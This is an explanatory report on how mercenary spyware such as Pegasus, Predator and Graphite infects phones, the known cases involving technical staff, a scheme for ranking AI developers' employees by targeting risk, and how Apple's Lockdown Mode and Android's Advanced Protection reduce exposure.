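# Protecting the personal phones of AI developers' staff from mercenary spyware

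## What mercenary spyware does to a phone

Mercenary spyware is phone-hacking software that private companies sell, mostly to governments, for use against chosen individuals. The buyer can use it to read the phone owner's messages, copy files, track the phone's location and listen through its microphone, usually without the owner noticing. Most known cases involve journalists, activists and politicians, but staff at AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models, carry the same makes of phone with the same flaws. A personal phone is one that the employee owns and the employer does not control, so the company's security team cannot inspect it or lock it down without the employee's help.

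Amnesty International defines commercial or mercenary spyware as surveillance products that companies develop and sell to governments. A full product includes exploits, which are pieces of code that use flaws in the phone's software to let the attacker in; an agent, which is the program that then runs on the phone and gathers data; and servers that receive and sort that data. According to Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), the government customer picks the target, writes the lure and monitors the results. The vendor supplies the rest, so the customer doesn't need the skill to build it. Google was tracking about 40 such vendors at the time.

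Criminals who spread ordinary malware mostly want money, and they send the same fake app or malicious link to thousands of people in the hope that a few will fall for it. Apple calls mercenary spyware attacks "vastly more sophisticated" and says they use exceptional resources to target a very small number of people and their devices.

Mercenary spyware is harder to distinguish from the tools that a state builds for itself. An intelligence agency may write its own tools and keep them, whereas a vendor sells to many agencies, but both use some of the same exploits. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, described attacks through Mongolian government websites in which Google suspects a Russian-backed group of using the same exploits as two vendors, Intellexa and NSO. Vendors may now use more new flaws than states do.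 Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted the zero-days of 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available, and for the first time attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. The distinction matters less than it may seem to somebody defending a phone, because fixing a flaw shuts out every group that relies on it.

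### The main vendors

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, the best-known mercenary spyware. In October 2025, a US court barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the damages it owed from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). Pegasus remains in use. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documents a 2026 infection in Serbia.

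Predator spyware is sold by Intellexa, an alliance of firms founded in 2019 by Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence commander. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives in February 2026. Intellexa was behind at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits that Google's analysts had documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*.

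Paragon makes Graphite and belongs to AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm in Florida. Smalley (2026) reported in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that Paragon was due to start trading on the Nasdaq as part of a merged company called REDLattice. Paragon's customers include the US immigration agency ICE, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

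### How an infection works

A modern phone runs each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reaching other apps' data unless the owner grants permission. Without that barrier, as Google points out, any downloaded game could read all of the owner's messages. Spyware has to get past the sandbox without triggering a permission request, which usually requires exploiting more than one flaw.

An operator who has a target's phone number starts by sending a link by text message or a file through a messaging app, or by planting code in a web page that the target is likely to visit. This material exploits a flaw in the app that opens it, such as the browser, and makes the app run the attacker's code. The app's sandbox limits that code to little more than the app itself can access. A second exploit breaks out of the sandbox, and a further one attacks the operating system to gain the highest level of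 privilege on the device, which gives access to all its data. The attack then installs the spyware agent, which runs in the background, collects what the operator asks for and sends it over the internet to the operator's servers.

Security researchers call the whole sequence an exploit chain. Charrier and colleagues found that several chains discovered in 2025 used three or more flaws, partly because phone makers keep adding barriers and attackers need another exploit for each. DarkSword, an iPhone chain that Google's analysts examined in *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), used six. Longer chains are also easier to break. After Citizen Lab exposed an NSO chain called FORCEDENTRY in 2021, Apple moved the handling of one type of image file into a stricter sandbox, and Google reports that this broke the chain.

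Spyware vendors may also be able to see the data their customers steal. NSO has long said that only its customers can see what Pegasus collects, but in December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that the company had full access to material that a previous Polish government had gathered with Pegasus. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reported that NSO had not responded to the allegation. It also cited an earlier Amnesty investigation that found evidence of Intellexa keeping a way into its customers' systems. The Amnesty evidence is firmer than Tusk's claim, which is so far unproven, and it means that a company whose employee's phone is infected may have to assume that the vendor can read the stolen data as well as the customer.

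### One click, or none

A zero-click attack works without any action by the target, whereas a one-click attack depends on the target doing something, typically opening a link. Vendors have a commercial reason to prefer zero-click attacks, since a wary person may not tap on even the best-designed lure.

One-click attacks are still common, and the victim may not notice anything wrong after clicking. In a 2022 campaign that Google traced to the Spanish vendor Variston, a one-time link infected the phone and then sent the visitor to Stack Overflow, a popular website for programmers.

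Zero-click attacks work because a phone processes incoming data before its owner looks at it. A messaging app, for example, has to decode a picture to show a preview. *Skip the Mac, Hit the iPhone* (Lange, 2026) compares three past attacks on Apple's iMessage. Each began with an ordinary type of attachment: a PDF disguised as an animated image, a digital pass containing images, and a watch face design. Each attachment triggered a flaw in the code that reads that type of file. In the first attack, FORCEDENTRY, the component that received the disguised PDF could handle more than 20 file types, and the attackers might have been able to use a flaw in the code for any of them.

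A phone's attack surface is all the features and apps through which an outsider can send data to the phone. Every file type, call feature and messaging app adds to the attack surface, even if the owner never uses it, and so does the radio hardware. Amnesty International describes some products that infect phones from nearby, through rogue Wi-Fi networks and fake mobile base stations, and others that are installed in an internet provider's network and silently redirect the target's browser to a page carrying an exploit.

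Even a fully updated phone is vulnerable to a zero-day, because there is no fix to install yet. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that Graphite had infected two journalists' phones through a zero-click attack earlier that year, while both phones were running the latest software.

### Surviving a restart

Persistence is the ability of spyware to survive a restart of the phone. Expensive spyware often lacks it. In an Intellexa price proposal that leaked in 2022, persistence was an optional extra that added €3 million to a base price of €8 million. Google explains that many customers decline it and plan to reinfect the target when needed, because spyware that stays on the phone is easier to find. A restart may well remove the spyware before anyone examines the phone, but it doesn't stop the operator from sending the same zero-click message again.

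### What the attacker gets

An attacker who controls a phone can read its WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage messages without breaking their end-to-end encryption. People who are careful about privacy often rely on this encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Nobody in between can read the message, including the app's maker. But the recipient's phone has to turn it back into plain text for a person to read, and the attacker can read it there too. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) lists encrypted messages among the things Pegasus can access, and describes the attacker as able to do anything the phone's user can do.

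The fullest public list of what spyware can take from a phone comes from the DarkSword case, in which Google recovered three different agents from infected iPhones. The table combines what those agents could take with what Citizen Lab, Rijtano and Google's earlier study report about Pegasus, Predator and similar products.

| Kind of access | What known spyware takes |
|---|---|
| Messages and calls | iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram data; text messages; email; call logs; recordings of calls |
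| Sign-ins | Saved passwords and keys; the list of signed-in accounts; browser cookies; login codes that arrive by text message |
| Files | Notes, calendar, photos, screenshots, cloud documents; all the files of any app the operator chooses |
| Surroundings | Live sound from the microphone; the camera |
| Location | Present position and location history; known Wi-Fi networks and their passwords |
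| Contacts | The address book, and records of the owner's dealings with the people in it |

A given product may not do all of this. GHOSTBLADE, one of the three DarkSword agents, copied a lot of data but did not run continuously and could not receive further commands. Another, GHOSTKNIFE, could record through the microphone. Both deleted the phone's crash reports, which are among the traces an investigator would look for.

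### An AI researcher's phone

A frontier model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model, are stored on servers in data centers, in files far too large for a phone. An attacker who infects a phone therefore doesn't get the model from it, and what they do get depends on how the phone's owner works.

If the company's chat app is on the phone, the spyware's operator can read the conversations that the app stores or displays. At an AI developer, these conversations may cover unreleased results, training methods, security problems and who has access to what. The calendar and contacts show who works together and when they meet, which helps the operator choose the next target.

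Sign-in approvals are probably the more serious matter. Many companies ask staff to confirm a login by tapping a prompt on their phone or typing in a code from it, on the assumption that a thief who has the password won't have the phone. An operator with the access that Citizen Lab describes effectively has both. Stolen cookies are a similar problem, because websites use them to recognize a browser that has already signed in. How far an intruder would get this way depends on the company's other checks, such as whether it accepts logins only from computers it manages.

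An infected phone can also pick up what people say near it, whether it is on the table during a meeting or in a pocket at lunch, even if it has no work apps or accounts. Attackers can also use private material against the phone's owner. In Mexico in 2017, somebody posted audio of a human rights worker's phone calls online, edited to make the speakers seem to be working with drug cartels. According to Google, Citizen Lab later confirmed that the phone had been infected with Pegasus. A person with access to valuable systems could face similar pressure.

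### Cost, shelf life and narrow targeting

Apple states that these attacks "cost millions of dollars and often have a short shelf life". The shelf life is short because an exploit works only until the phone's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, so an attacker who uses one widely risks losing it. Apple also states that the vast majority of users will never be targeted, but it has sent warnings to people in more than 150 countries since 2021.

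The millions that agencies pay for mercenary spyware are mostly an entry fee. Under the leaked Intellexa proposal, €8 million let the customer run the spyware on ten phones at a time and carry out up to 100 infections, which comes to €80,000 per infection if the customer used them all. Once an agency has paid, adding another target uses part of that allowance. The base price covered only phones inside the customer's own country and on that country's SIM cards; SIM cards from five more countries cost a further €1.2 million. If a fix disabled an exploit during the first year, Intellexa would supply a new one, so the exploits' short shelf life was less of a problem for the buyer.

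Prices may also fall. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to find flaws and write exploits faster, but they also expect defenders to use it to find and fix flaws.

DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain, is the clearest exception to the usual pattern of rare attacks on single targets. From November 2025, Google saw several vendors and suspected state groups use it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. A suspected Russian espionage group planted it on ordinary Ukrainian websites, where it could reach visitors whose iPhones ran a vulnerable version of iOS. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple fixed most of them before releasing iOS 26.3, but the group's campaign was still active in March 2026.

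## Judging who is likely to be targeted

An AI developer's staff may well be exceptions to Apple's statement that most people will never face mercenary spyware. Past cases are the best available guide to which employees an attacker might choose. They suggest that attackers look for people with access to secrets, and that travel, a public profile, and family or political ties can also put a person at risk.

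The evidence for these cases varies a lot. A case is forensically confirmed if investigators have found the spyware itself, or traces on the phone that match it. It is disputed if specialists disagree about whether the traces point to an attack. In other cases, the only evidence is that Apple or another company warned the phone's owner, and nobody has published an examination of the phone. As CyberInsider explains, a warning from Apple means the company has detected signs of an attempted attack, which may have failed. Apple does not name the attacker.

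### People who hold technical secrets

The closest parallel to an AI developer is Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company headquartered in Moscow. In *A matter of triangulation*, Kaspersky (2023) announced that attackers had put spyware on several dozen iPhones belonging to its middle and senior managers. Kaspersky named the zero-click attack, which began with an invisible iMessage, Operation Triangulation. The spyware sent back microphone recordings, photos from messaging apps and the phone's location. According to Computer Weekly, the operators could set it to stop recording when the screen was in use.

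Kaspersky noticed the attack in early 2023, when the system that gathers its network's security logs flagged odd traffic from Apple devices on the office Wi-Fi. Its researchers went through the recorded traffic and found that each phone had contacted Apple's iMessage servers, downloaded a few kilobytes, and then exchanged data for less than a minute with a web address containing the word "backuprabbit". Each phone then opened a longer connection to one of five other unfamiliar addresses. Encryption kept the researchers from reading the traffic, but the pattern was suspicious enough that they collected phones from around the office. They assumed that the attackers were listening through the microphones and reading staff messages, so they discussed the investigation only in person, with the phones in airplane mode and sometimes in bags that block radio signals.

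Over several months, the researchers recovered every stage of the attack, including four zero-day exploits that they reported to Apple, so this case is forensically confirmed. The oldest traces they found dated from 2019, according to the company's first technical report, quoted in *Operation Triangulation* (Schneier, 2023). The attackers had therefore probably been at work for about four years before a company that specializes in finding malware noticed them. An AI developer with less interest in phones could have missed them for longer, which is one reason the shortage of confirmed cases at AI developers is weak evidence that their staff haven't been targeted.

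An AI developer could monitor its own office network in the same way without touching personal phones. This would catch only some attacks, because phones also use the mobile network. Kaspersky published a log entry from September 2022 in which the suspicious process on an infected phone sent and received all its data over the mobile network, where office monitoring could not have detected it.

It is still unclear who was behind Operation Triangulation. Russia's security service, the FSB, accused US intelligence of hacking iPhones in Russia and suggested that Apple had helped. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple denied ever helping a government break into iPhones, and that the US National Security Agency declined to comment. In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) announced that Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that Google had recently described, was an updated version of the software behind Triangulation.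 *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that two former employees of L3Harris, a US defense contractor, told TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had developed at least part of Coruna. These findings suggest that code from a US contractor ended up on the phones of Kaspersky's managers, but they don't establish who put it there. If that is right, Triangulation was closer to a state operation than to the usual trade in mercenary spyware, though the managers lost the same kinds of data either way.

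Kaspersky was confident that it was not the main target. The FSB claimed that the attacks had also reached SIM cards registered to diplomats in Russia from NATO countries, Israel and China. Staff at a technology company may therefore be attacked as part of a campaign against a whole country or sector, even if nobody has singled out their employer.

*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) mentions that state hackers have also targeted researchers at Trenchant, which develops exploits for the US government and its allies. One of them, a developer of iPhone exploits, received a warning from Apple on March 5, 2025, according to a summary of a TechCrunch report by Qi'anxin Threat Intelligence Center, a Chinese security group. The attacker is unknown, and the notification is the only evidence in the case.

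Trenchant had dismissed the developer a few weeks before the warning because it suspected him of leaking exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat and had no access to the Chrome work. Peter Williams, the general manager who ran the leak investigation and dismissed him, was selling the company's exploits to a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years. Before he admitted this, Qi'anxin had speculated that the exploits leaked through the developers' hacked phones. Williams's guilty plea explains the leak without that theory, and no evidence remains that the attack on the developer's phone yielded anything.

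The former Trenchant developer's case is still useful to AI developers because he was not a public figure, and the most likely reason to attack his phone was what he knew about breaking into iPhones. He no longer worked at Trenchant when the warning came, so the company had no control over his phone and little reason to look after him. People who leave an AI developer likewise remain worth attacking until what they know about its training methods is out of date.

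### People in the wrong place

One group of US diplomats came under attack because of where they worked. In December 2021, Reuters reported that an unknown attacker had used NSO's spyware against the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning the country. Apple had warned them, and they were easy to recognize as government staff because they had linked their official email addresses to their Apple accounts. NSO said it had no indication that its tools had been used in this way, but it cut off the customers concerned. The public account depends on Apple's warnings and on unnamed people who knew about them, so this case also belongs in the notification grade. It is not known what the attacker took.

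NSO has long maintained that its spyware cannot infect phones with US numbers. According to Reuters, the employees in this case had foreign numbers. Intellexa's leaked price list set similar limits by country and SIM card. An engineer who spends most of the year in California may therefore be out of reach of many spyware buyers until they travel to another country or use a foreign SIM card. But these limits are commercial rather than technical, and a vendor can lift them for a fee.

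### Prominent people, and the people around them

The best-known case involving a technology executive is also one of the least well supported. In April 2018, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos exchanged phone numbers over WhatsApp with Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. On May 1, the prince's account sent Bezos a large video file that "arrived unexpectedly and without explanation", according to the forensic report quoted by GeekWire. FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, later examined Bezos's iPhone and found that it had sent out an average of 430 kilobytes of data a day in the six months before the message. Within hours of the message, that rose to 126 megabytes, and it stayed at about 101 megabytes a day for months, according to Vice. FTI concluded with "medium to high confidence" that the file had been used to hack the phone, E-Commerce Times reported.

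FTI never found any spyware. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told CyberScoop that its report contained "lots of odd circumstantial evidence, for sure, but no smoking gun". The video had come with an encrypted downloader, which FTI considered virtually impossible to decrypt because of WhatsApp's encryption. 9to5Mac quoted Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, who disagreed and said the data FTI had copied from the phone should include what was needed to decrypt the file. FTI also lacked the password for the phone's backups. When it wrote its report, it had not yet examined the root file system, where skilled attackers often hide their tools. The iPhone security expert Will Strafach told Fortune (2020) that an examination without that step was not thorough.

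The jump in outgoing data is the strongest part of FTI's case. Spyware copying files would probably cause such a jump, and the timing is hard to dismiss. But an iPhone also sends out far more data if its owner turns on a cloud backup or starts sharing videos, and only a fuller examination could have told these explanations apart. MIT Technology Review's *UN calls for investigation of Saudis allegedly hacking Jeff Bezos* reports that Saudi Arabia's embassy in Washington called the accusation "absurd" and that NSO, whose Pegasus spyware the Saudi government had reportedly bought, denied any involvement.

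In January 2020, two UN-appointed human rights experts, Agnès Callamard and David Kaye, called for an investigation in response to FTI's findings. In a statement published by Freedex (2020), they argued that Saudi Arabia had run an online campaign against Bezos mainly because he owned *The Washington Post*. The newspaper had employed Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in October 2018. If they were right about the motive, the risk to Bezos came from an investment unrelated to Amazon's technology. A security team that looks only at an executive's work for the company would miss such a risk.

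A prominent person's phone can also help an attacker reach other people. In 2025, somebody pretending to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, texted and called governors, senators and business leaders from a number that wasn't hers. Klepper (2025), in *‘The world is in a mobile security crisis’*, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the impersonator had apparently obtained the contacts in Wiles's personal phone. How the impersonator got them is unclear. Spyware could have been used, but a stolen password for an online account that stores the address book would have been enough. There is no public forensic evidence or threat notification, so this does not count as a spyware case. An attacker could use an AI executive's address book in the same way. It would probably contain private numbers for researchers, board members, investors and government officials, many of whom would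 reply to a message that claimed to come from the executive.

Attackers also go through relatives or staff to reach a person whose own phone is hard to infect. In Mexico, Citizen Lab found that operators had sent Pegasus links to the teenage son of the investigative journalist Carmen Aristegui. It later documented attacks on spouses, parents and employees of Catalan politicians. Relatives and staff can be useful to attackers even if they know no secrets. A partner's infected phone can pick up the target's conversations at home, and an assistant's phone may show the target's email and calendar.

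### The NICKNAME dispute

The most direct evidence about staff at AI companies comes from iVerify, a firm that sells phone security and so has a commercial interest in such findings. In June 2025, it reported suspicious activity on iPhones belonging to people at political campaigns, media organizations, AI companies and governments in the United States and the European Union (iVerify, 2025). It suspected a zero-click attack through iMessage. Apple denies that any attack took place.

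iVerify's software collects crash logs, the records that a phone makes when one of its programs fails. An exploit often works by making a program misuse its memory, and a failed or clumsy attempt may crash the program, so an unusual crash is a reason to look more closely. Between April 2024 and January 2025, the firm gathered logs from nearly 50,000 devices. A few of them contained a rare crash in imagent, the part of the iPhone's software that handles iMessage traffic.

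iVerify's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, traces the crashes to the way imagent handled nickname updates. An iMessage user can choose a name and photo for other people to see, and the phone sends contacts an update when these change. One part of imagent could change a list of updates while another part was still reading it. If several updates arrived in quick succession, the second part could read memory that the phone had already released for other uses, and imagent crashed. A skilled attacker can sometimes control what is in the released memory and use the error to run code. iVerify called the flaw NICKNAME. Apple fixed it in iOS 18.3 by having imagent read from a copy of the list that could not change.

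The flaw was real, as Apple agrees, but whether anybody used it is disputed. iVerify recovered no exploit and thought that an attacker would have needed other flaws, for example to find the right place in the phone's memory. In its own tests, iVerify could send a nickname update only when the sender and recipient had been in contact before, and it did not know how an attacker would get around this.

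The firm believed that six phones had been targeted. Four of them had the telltale crash, and its public summary describes the other two as showing "clear signs of successful exploitation". In its more cautious technical report, the firm expresses moderate confidence that the crashes came from attempted attacks and that at least one phone was compromised, but acknowledges that it has no definitive proof. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* reports three phones with the crash rather than four.

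iVerify made much of how rare the crashes were. Its text puts them at less than 0.001% of all the crash logs it collected, although the table in the same report gives 0.0016%. The discrepancy makes little difference, because an ordinary bug that needs unusual timing would also cause few crashes. What matters more is whose phones crashed. According to iVerify, every owner was somebody whom a foreign government might plausibly target. All of them had either been targets of the Chinese state before, or had business interests or political activities that would concern it. One reported being physically followed or watched.

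The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 50,000 owners would have fit a similar description. If one in ten would have, the chance of four unrelated crashes all happening to such people is one in 10,000. If half would have, it is one in 16. iVerify says the great majority of its users are ordinary consumers and employees, which suggests the lower proportion. But "likely to be targeted" is a loose category, and it is easier to find reasons to put someone in it after their phone has crashed suspiciously. People in politics and the media may also exchange messages with unusually many contacts, which would give an ordinary bug more chances to crash their phones.

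A senior EU official received a threat notification from Apple about 30 days after the crash appeared on the official's phone. The notification is good evidence that somebody targeted the official, but it doesn't show that they used NICKNAME, and Apple evidently doesn't think they did.

On another phone, several folders for message attachments changed about 20 seconds after the crash and were later found empty. Something similar happened on the same phone about 80 days later. Spyware that deletes the message it arrived in would leave this kind of trace, and Kaspersky found emptied attachment folders on the phones in Operation Triangulation. But Kaspersky called them a weak indicator, and it also had suspicious network traffic and an unexplained process as evidence, while iVerify had only the crash. iVerify acknowledged that the owner might have deleted a lot of messages at once, though it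 found the timing, outside business hours, hard to explain that way.

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said that the company had thoroughly analyzed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed with the claim of a targeted attack. He said that data from Apple's devices pointed to "a conventional software bug", that iVerify had not supplied meaningful technical evidence to the contrary, and that Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* printed his statement in full.

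Apple has its own interest here, since it sells the iPhone partly on security. But it is also better placed than iVerify to know, because it can draw on crash reports from many more phones. If the same crash appeared regularly on the phones of people whom no government would bother to attack, iVerify's main argument would fail. Krstić's statement includes no figures that would let an outsider check whether this happens. Apple also routinely warns users about spyware attacks, so a general reluctance to admit that iPhones get hacked doesn't explain its denial very well.

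iVerify replied to doubts in advance by saying that independent experts had vetted its findings, among them Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple security. As the firm describes it, though, these experts were confident that attackers are compromising phones in the United States, which is a broader claim than that they used this bug. The firm also promised to publish any further findings when its investigation ended.

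NICKNAME is best treated as a disputed case in which Apple's explanation is somewhat more likely, because iVerify presented neither an exploit nor spyware. Even if iVerify was right, few of the six people were from AI companies, and Axios mentions only one such company. Operation Triangulation gives AI developers a better reason to protect their staff, because investigators recovered the spyware from the phones of people doing comparable work.

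### Sorting staff into three tiers

Few companies can give every employee the same help with a personal phone, and strict settings are a nuisance for people who don't need them. A security team can decide where to start by scoring each person from 0 to 2 on each of the four things that put people at risk in past cases. There are far too few cases to estimate anyone's odds of being targeted, so the scores only rank people against each other.

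| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary office systems only | Confidential plans, staff records or discussions of unreleased work | Model weights, training methods or security systems, or the power to grant others access to them |
| Public profile | Outsiders can't easily connect the person with sensitive work | Papers or online profiles show what the person works on | The person is well known or speaks for the company |
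| Travel | Little or no travel abroad | Occasional trips abroad | Frequent trips to, or residence in, a country whose government is known to use spyware |
| Family or political exposure | None known | Close relatives live under a government that might put pressure on them | The person or a close relative is active in politics, journalism or activism that a government opposes |

A total of 4 or more puts a person in the top tier, 2 or 3 in the middle tier, and 0 or 1 in the bottom tier. Anybody who has received a threat notification, or a credible warning from the police or an intelligence agency, goes in the top tier whatever the total. An attacker who has tried before had a reason to target that person, and the reason may still apply.

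Here is how three typical employees might score.

| | Access | Profile | Travel | Exposure | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Top |
| Researcher with access to training secrets | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Middle |
| Recruiter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bottom |

The executive would be in the top tier even without foreign travel or relatives abroad. The team should still ask about outside interests, given what may have happened to Bezos. An executive who owns a stake in a newspaper or funds a political campaign would score 2 for exposure.

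The researcher is the hardest of the three to place because one more point would move them to the top tier. A conference abroad adds a point for travel and brings the total to 4, so the researcher belongs there during the trip and for some time afterward. Having parents in a country that pressures emigrants' families would have the same effect permanently. Two researchers who work on the same model can therefore be in different tiers.

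The recruiter can't access the company's models but knows who is about to join and which team they will work for. Recruiters also have to open files and links from strangers every day, which makes them easier to attack but not more valuable as targets. The sensible response is to open job applications on a work computer instead of the personal phone. If the recruiter starts flying to conferences abroad to meet candidates, the total rises to 2, which moves the recruiter into the middle tier.

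One way to test a scheme like this is to score people whom attackers are known to have targeted. The developer at Trenchant would have scored 2 for access and perhaps nothing else, which puts him in the middle tier. Many of Kaspersky's middle managers and a junior diplomat in Uganda would also have been in that tier. The middle tier therefore needs real protection. A company that secured its executives and gave everyone else only a web page of advice would have missed most of these victims.

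Assistants and relatives need a separate rule, because their scores may be close to zero. An assistant who can read an executive's email or manage their calendar should be in the executive's tier. The company should offer the same help to partners and anyone else who shares a home with a person in the top tier. It has no authority over relatives, but it can pay for a newer phone, send somebody to help with the settings, and make sure the family knows whom to call if a warning arrives. For children, the most useful step may be to keep their phones out of the room where a parent takes work calls.

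The company already knows who has access to what, but the scores also depend on employees' politics and relatives abroad, which it has no general right to know about. Employees could instead score their own exposure and tell the security team only the number. The team also needs to make clear that a high score does not mean an employee is under suspicion. Someone with family in China or Iran is more likely to be targeted, and will be less willing to report a strange message if doing so might cost them access to their work.

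The scores go out of date quickly, because a researcher may become well known after one paper or move to a job with access to model weights. The team should review each person's score at least twice a year, and whenever that person changes jobs, plans a trip or receives a warning. After people leave, the company can keep offering them help for about a year, and longer for those who knew the most about how it trains its models.

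## Turning on Lockdown Mode or Android's Advanced Protection

Apple and Google each offer a hardened mode, an optional setting that disables features attackers exploit. Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022, and Google introduced Advanced Protection for Android in 2025. Both are free and take a few minutes to turn on, so they are a sensible first step for anyone in the top or middle tier. Lockdown Mode mostly removes features, including some that people use every day, while Advanced Protection mostly turns on existing Android defenses and stops anyone from turning them off one by one.

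### What Lockdown Mode turns off

The restrictions on Apple's Messages app matter most against zero-click attacks. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, the app blocks most attachments except certain images, videos and audio. Past iMessage attacks began with such attachments, and blocking each file type reduces the amount of code an attacker can target. The phone still decodes the types it accepts, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in the code that handles them.

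Messages also stops showing link previews, which the phone would otherwise process before the owner decided whether to open the link. Web addresses appear as plain text, and the owner has to copy them into the browser. This helps against one-click attacks because nobody can open a link by tapping it accidentally, though someone who is fooled by the message can still paste the address.

These limits apply to Messages but not to every way of sending a file. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a security team called Calif got past Lockdown Mode on an iPhone 18 Pro with a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for passing files between nearby devices.

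A FaceTime call gives a stranger another way to send data to a phone before anybody answers. Lockdown Mode blocks incoming FaceTime calls unless the owner has called that person within the past 30 days. It also blocks invitations to Apple services, such as a request to manage a home in the Home app, from anyone the owner hasn't invited before. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Pegasus attack that went through HomeKit, Apple's smart-home software. Lockdown Mode still lets through ordinary phone calls and plain text messages from anybody.

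Lockdown Mode doesn't change which files and calls other companies' messaging apps accept, although WhatsApp has its own strict setting. Mader and colleagues think Apple concentrates on its own apps because they have deeper system access than App Store apps can get, which makes flaws in them more valuable to attackers. Lockdown Mode therefore offers less protection to people who mostly message on WhatsApp, whose users NSO has attacked.

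Web pages are the other large part of the attack surface, because almost every page sends the phone JavaScript code to run. To run this code faster, the browser translates the parts that run often into machine instructions while the page is open, a process called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. The compiler leaves out safety checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. If the analysis is wrong, a malicious page may be able to read or change memory it shouldn't have access to. According to figures in Daring Fireball's *Microsoft Edge Has an ‘Enhanced Security’ Mode That Disables the JIT* (2024), about 45% of the flaws found since 2019 in Chrome's JavaScript engine involved JIT compilation, as did more than half of the exploits that attackers used against Chrome.

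Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* confirms that the mode disables JIT compilation. This slows pages that depend heavily on JavaScript. *Fake Lockdown Mode*, by Jamf, a company that makes software for managing Apple devices, says the JavaScript engine loses up to 95% of its performance.

Apple describes the other blocked web technologies only in general terms. The digital rights group EFF lists WebAssembly, a format for running demanding programs in a browser. *Analyzing iOS 16 Lockdown Mode* (2022), a hands-on test, found that Safari also lost functions that websites use for live audio and video, so a video meeting in the browser may fail. Safari also stopped displaying TIFF, JPEG 2000 and PDF images. Switching browsers doesn't generally help, because the limits apply to every browser that uses WebKit, the engine behind Safari, according to MacRumors.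 A security team that wants the exact list can look in WebKit's public source code, where Niwa (2024) gathered the settings in one file under the heading *Specify which features are disabled for lockdown mode in UnifiedWebPreferences.yaml*.

Lockdown Mode also turns off 2G, an old mobile standard with weak protection against eavesdropping. A fake base station can push a phone down to 2G to intercept its traffic, and turning 2G off prevents this. The mode may also turn off 3G, as iDrop News' *The iPhone’s Lockdown Mode Is Still a Hacker’s Worst Nightmare* reports, but Apple's current list names only 2G. The same article says public Wi-Fi is out of the question. According to Apple, the phone leaves any nonsecure network when the owner turns the mode on, and afterward doesn't join one automatically. The owner can presumably still join a rogue network manually.

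In Lockdown Mode, the phone must be unlocked before it can connect to a computer or accessory. This hinders the extraction devices that police or border officers plug into locked phones, but doesn't help if someone makes the owner unlock the phone. The mode also blocks new configuration profiles, files that change a phone's settings, so it affects how an employer can manage the phone.

Lockdown Mode also removes the location from photos that the owner shares. This limits what the owner gives away but doesn't block a way into the phone. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does Lockdown Mode affect location data?* (2026) confirmed the removal in a test, but found that the owner can still save unmodified originals, which keep all their location data.

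### What Advanced Protection does on Android

Android's Advanced Protection mode protects the phone, while Google's older Advanced Protection Program protects a Google account from phishing and harmful downloads. *Google's Advanced Protection Arrives on Android* describes the mode as an extension of the program and warns readers not to confuse either with Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which adds end-to-end encryption to most iCloud data. Pixel phones also have a "Lockdown" option, but EFF explains that it only disables fingerprint and face unlocking until the owner enters a PIN or password.

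An employee with an Android phone should use both Advanced Protection mode and Google's Advanced Protection Program for accounts, because the mode doesn't stop a thief with a stolen password from reading the employee's contacts or backups online.

Several Advanced Protection settings make an exploit chain harder to build. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* explains that the mode turns off Chrome's JavaScript optimizer, which removes much the same attack route as Apple's block on JIT compilation. The mode also turns off WebGPU, which gives web pages access to the phone's graphics chip. Chrome uses encrypted HTTPS connections wherever it can, which hinders attacks through an internet provider's network.

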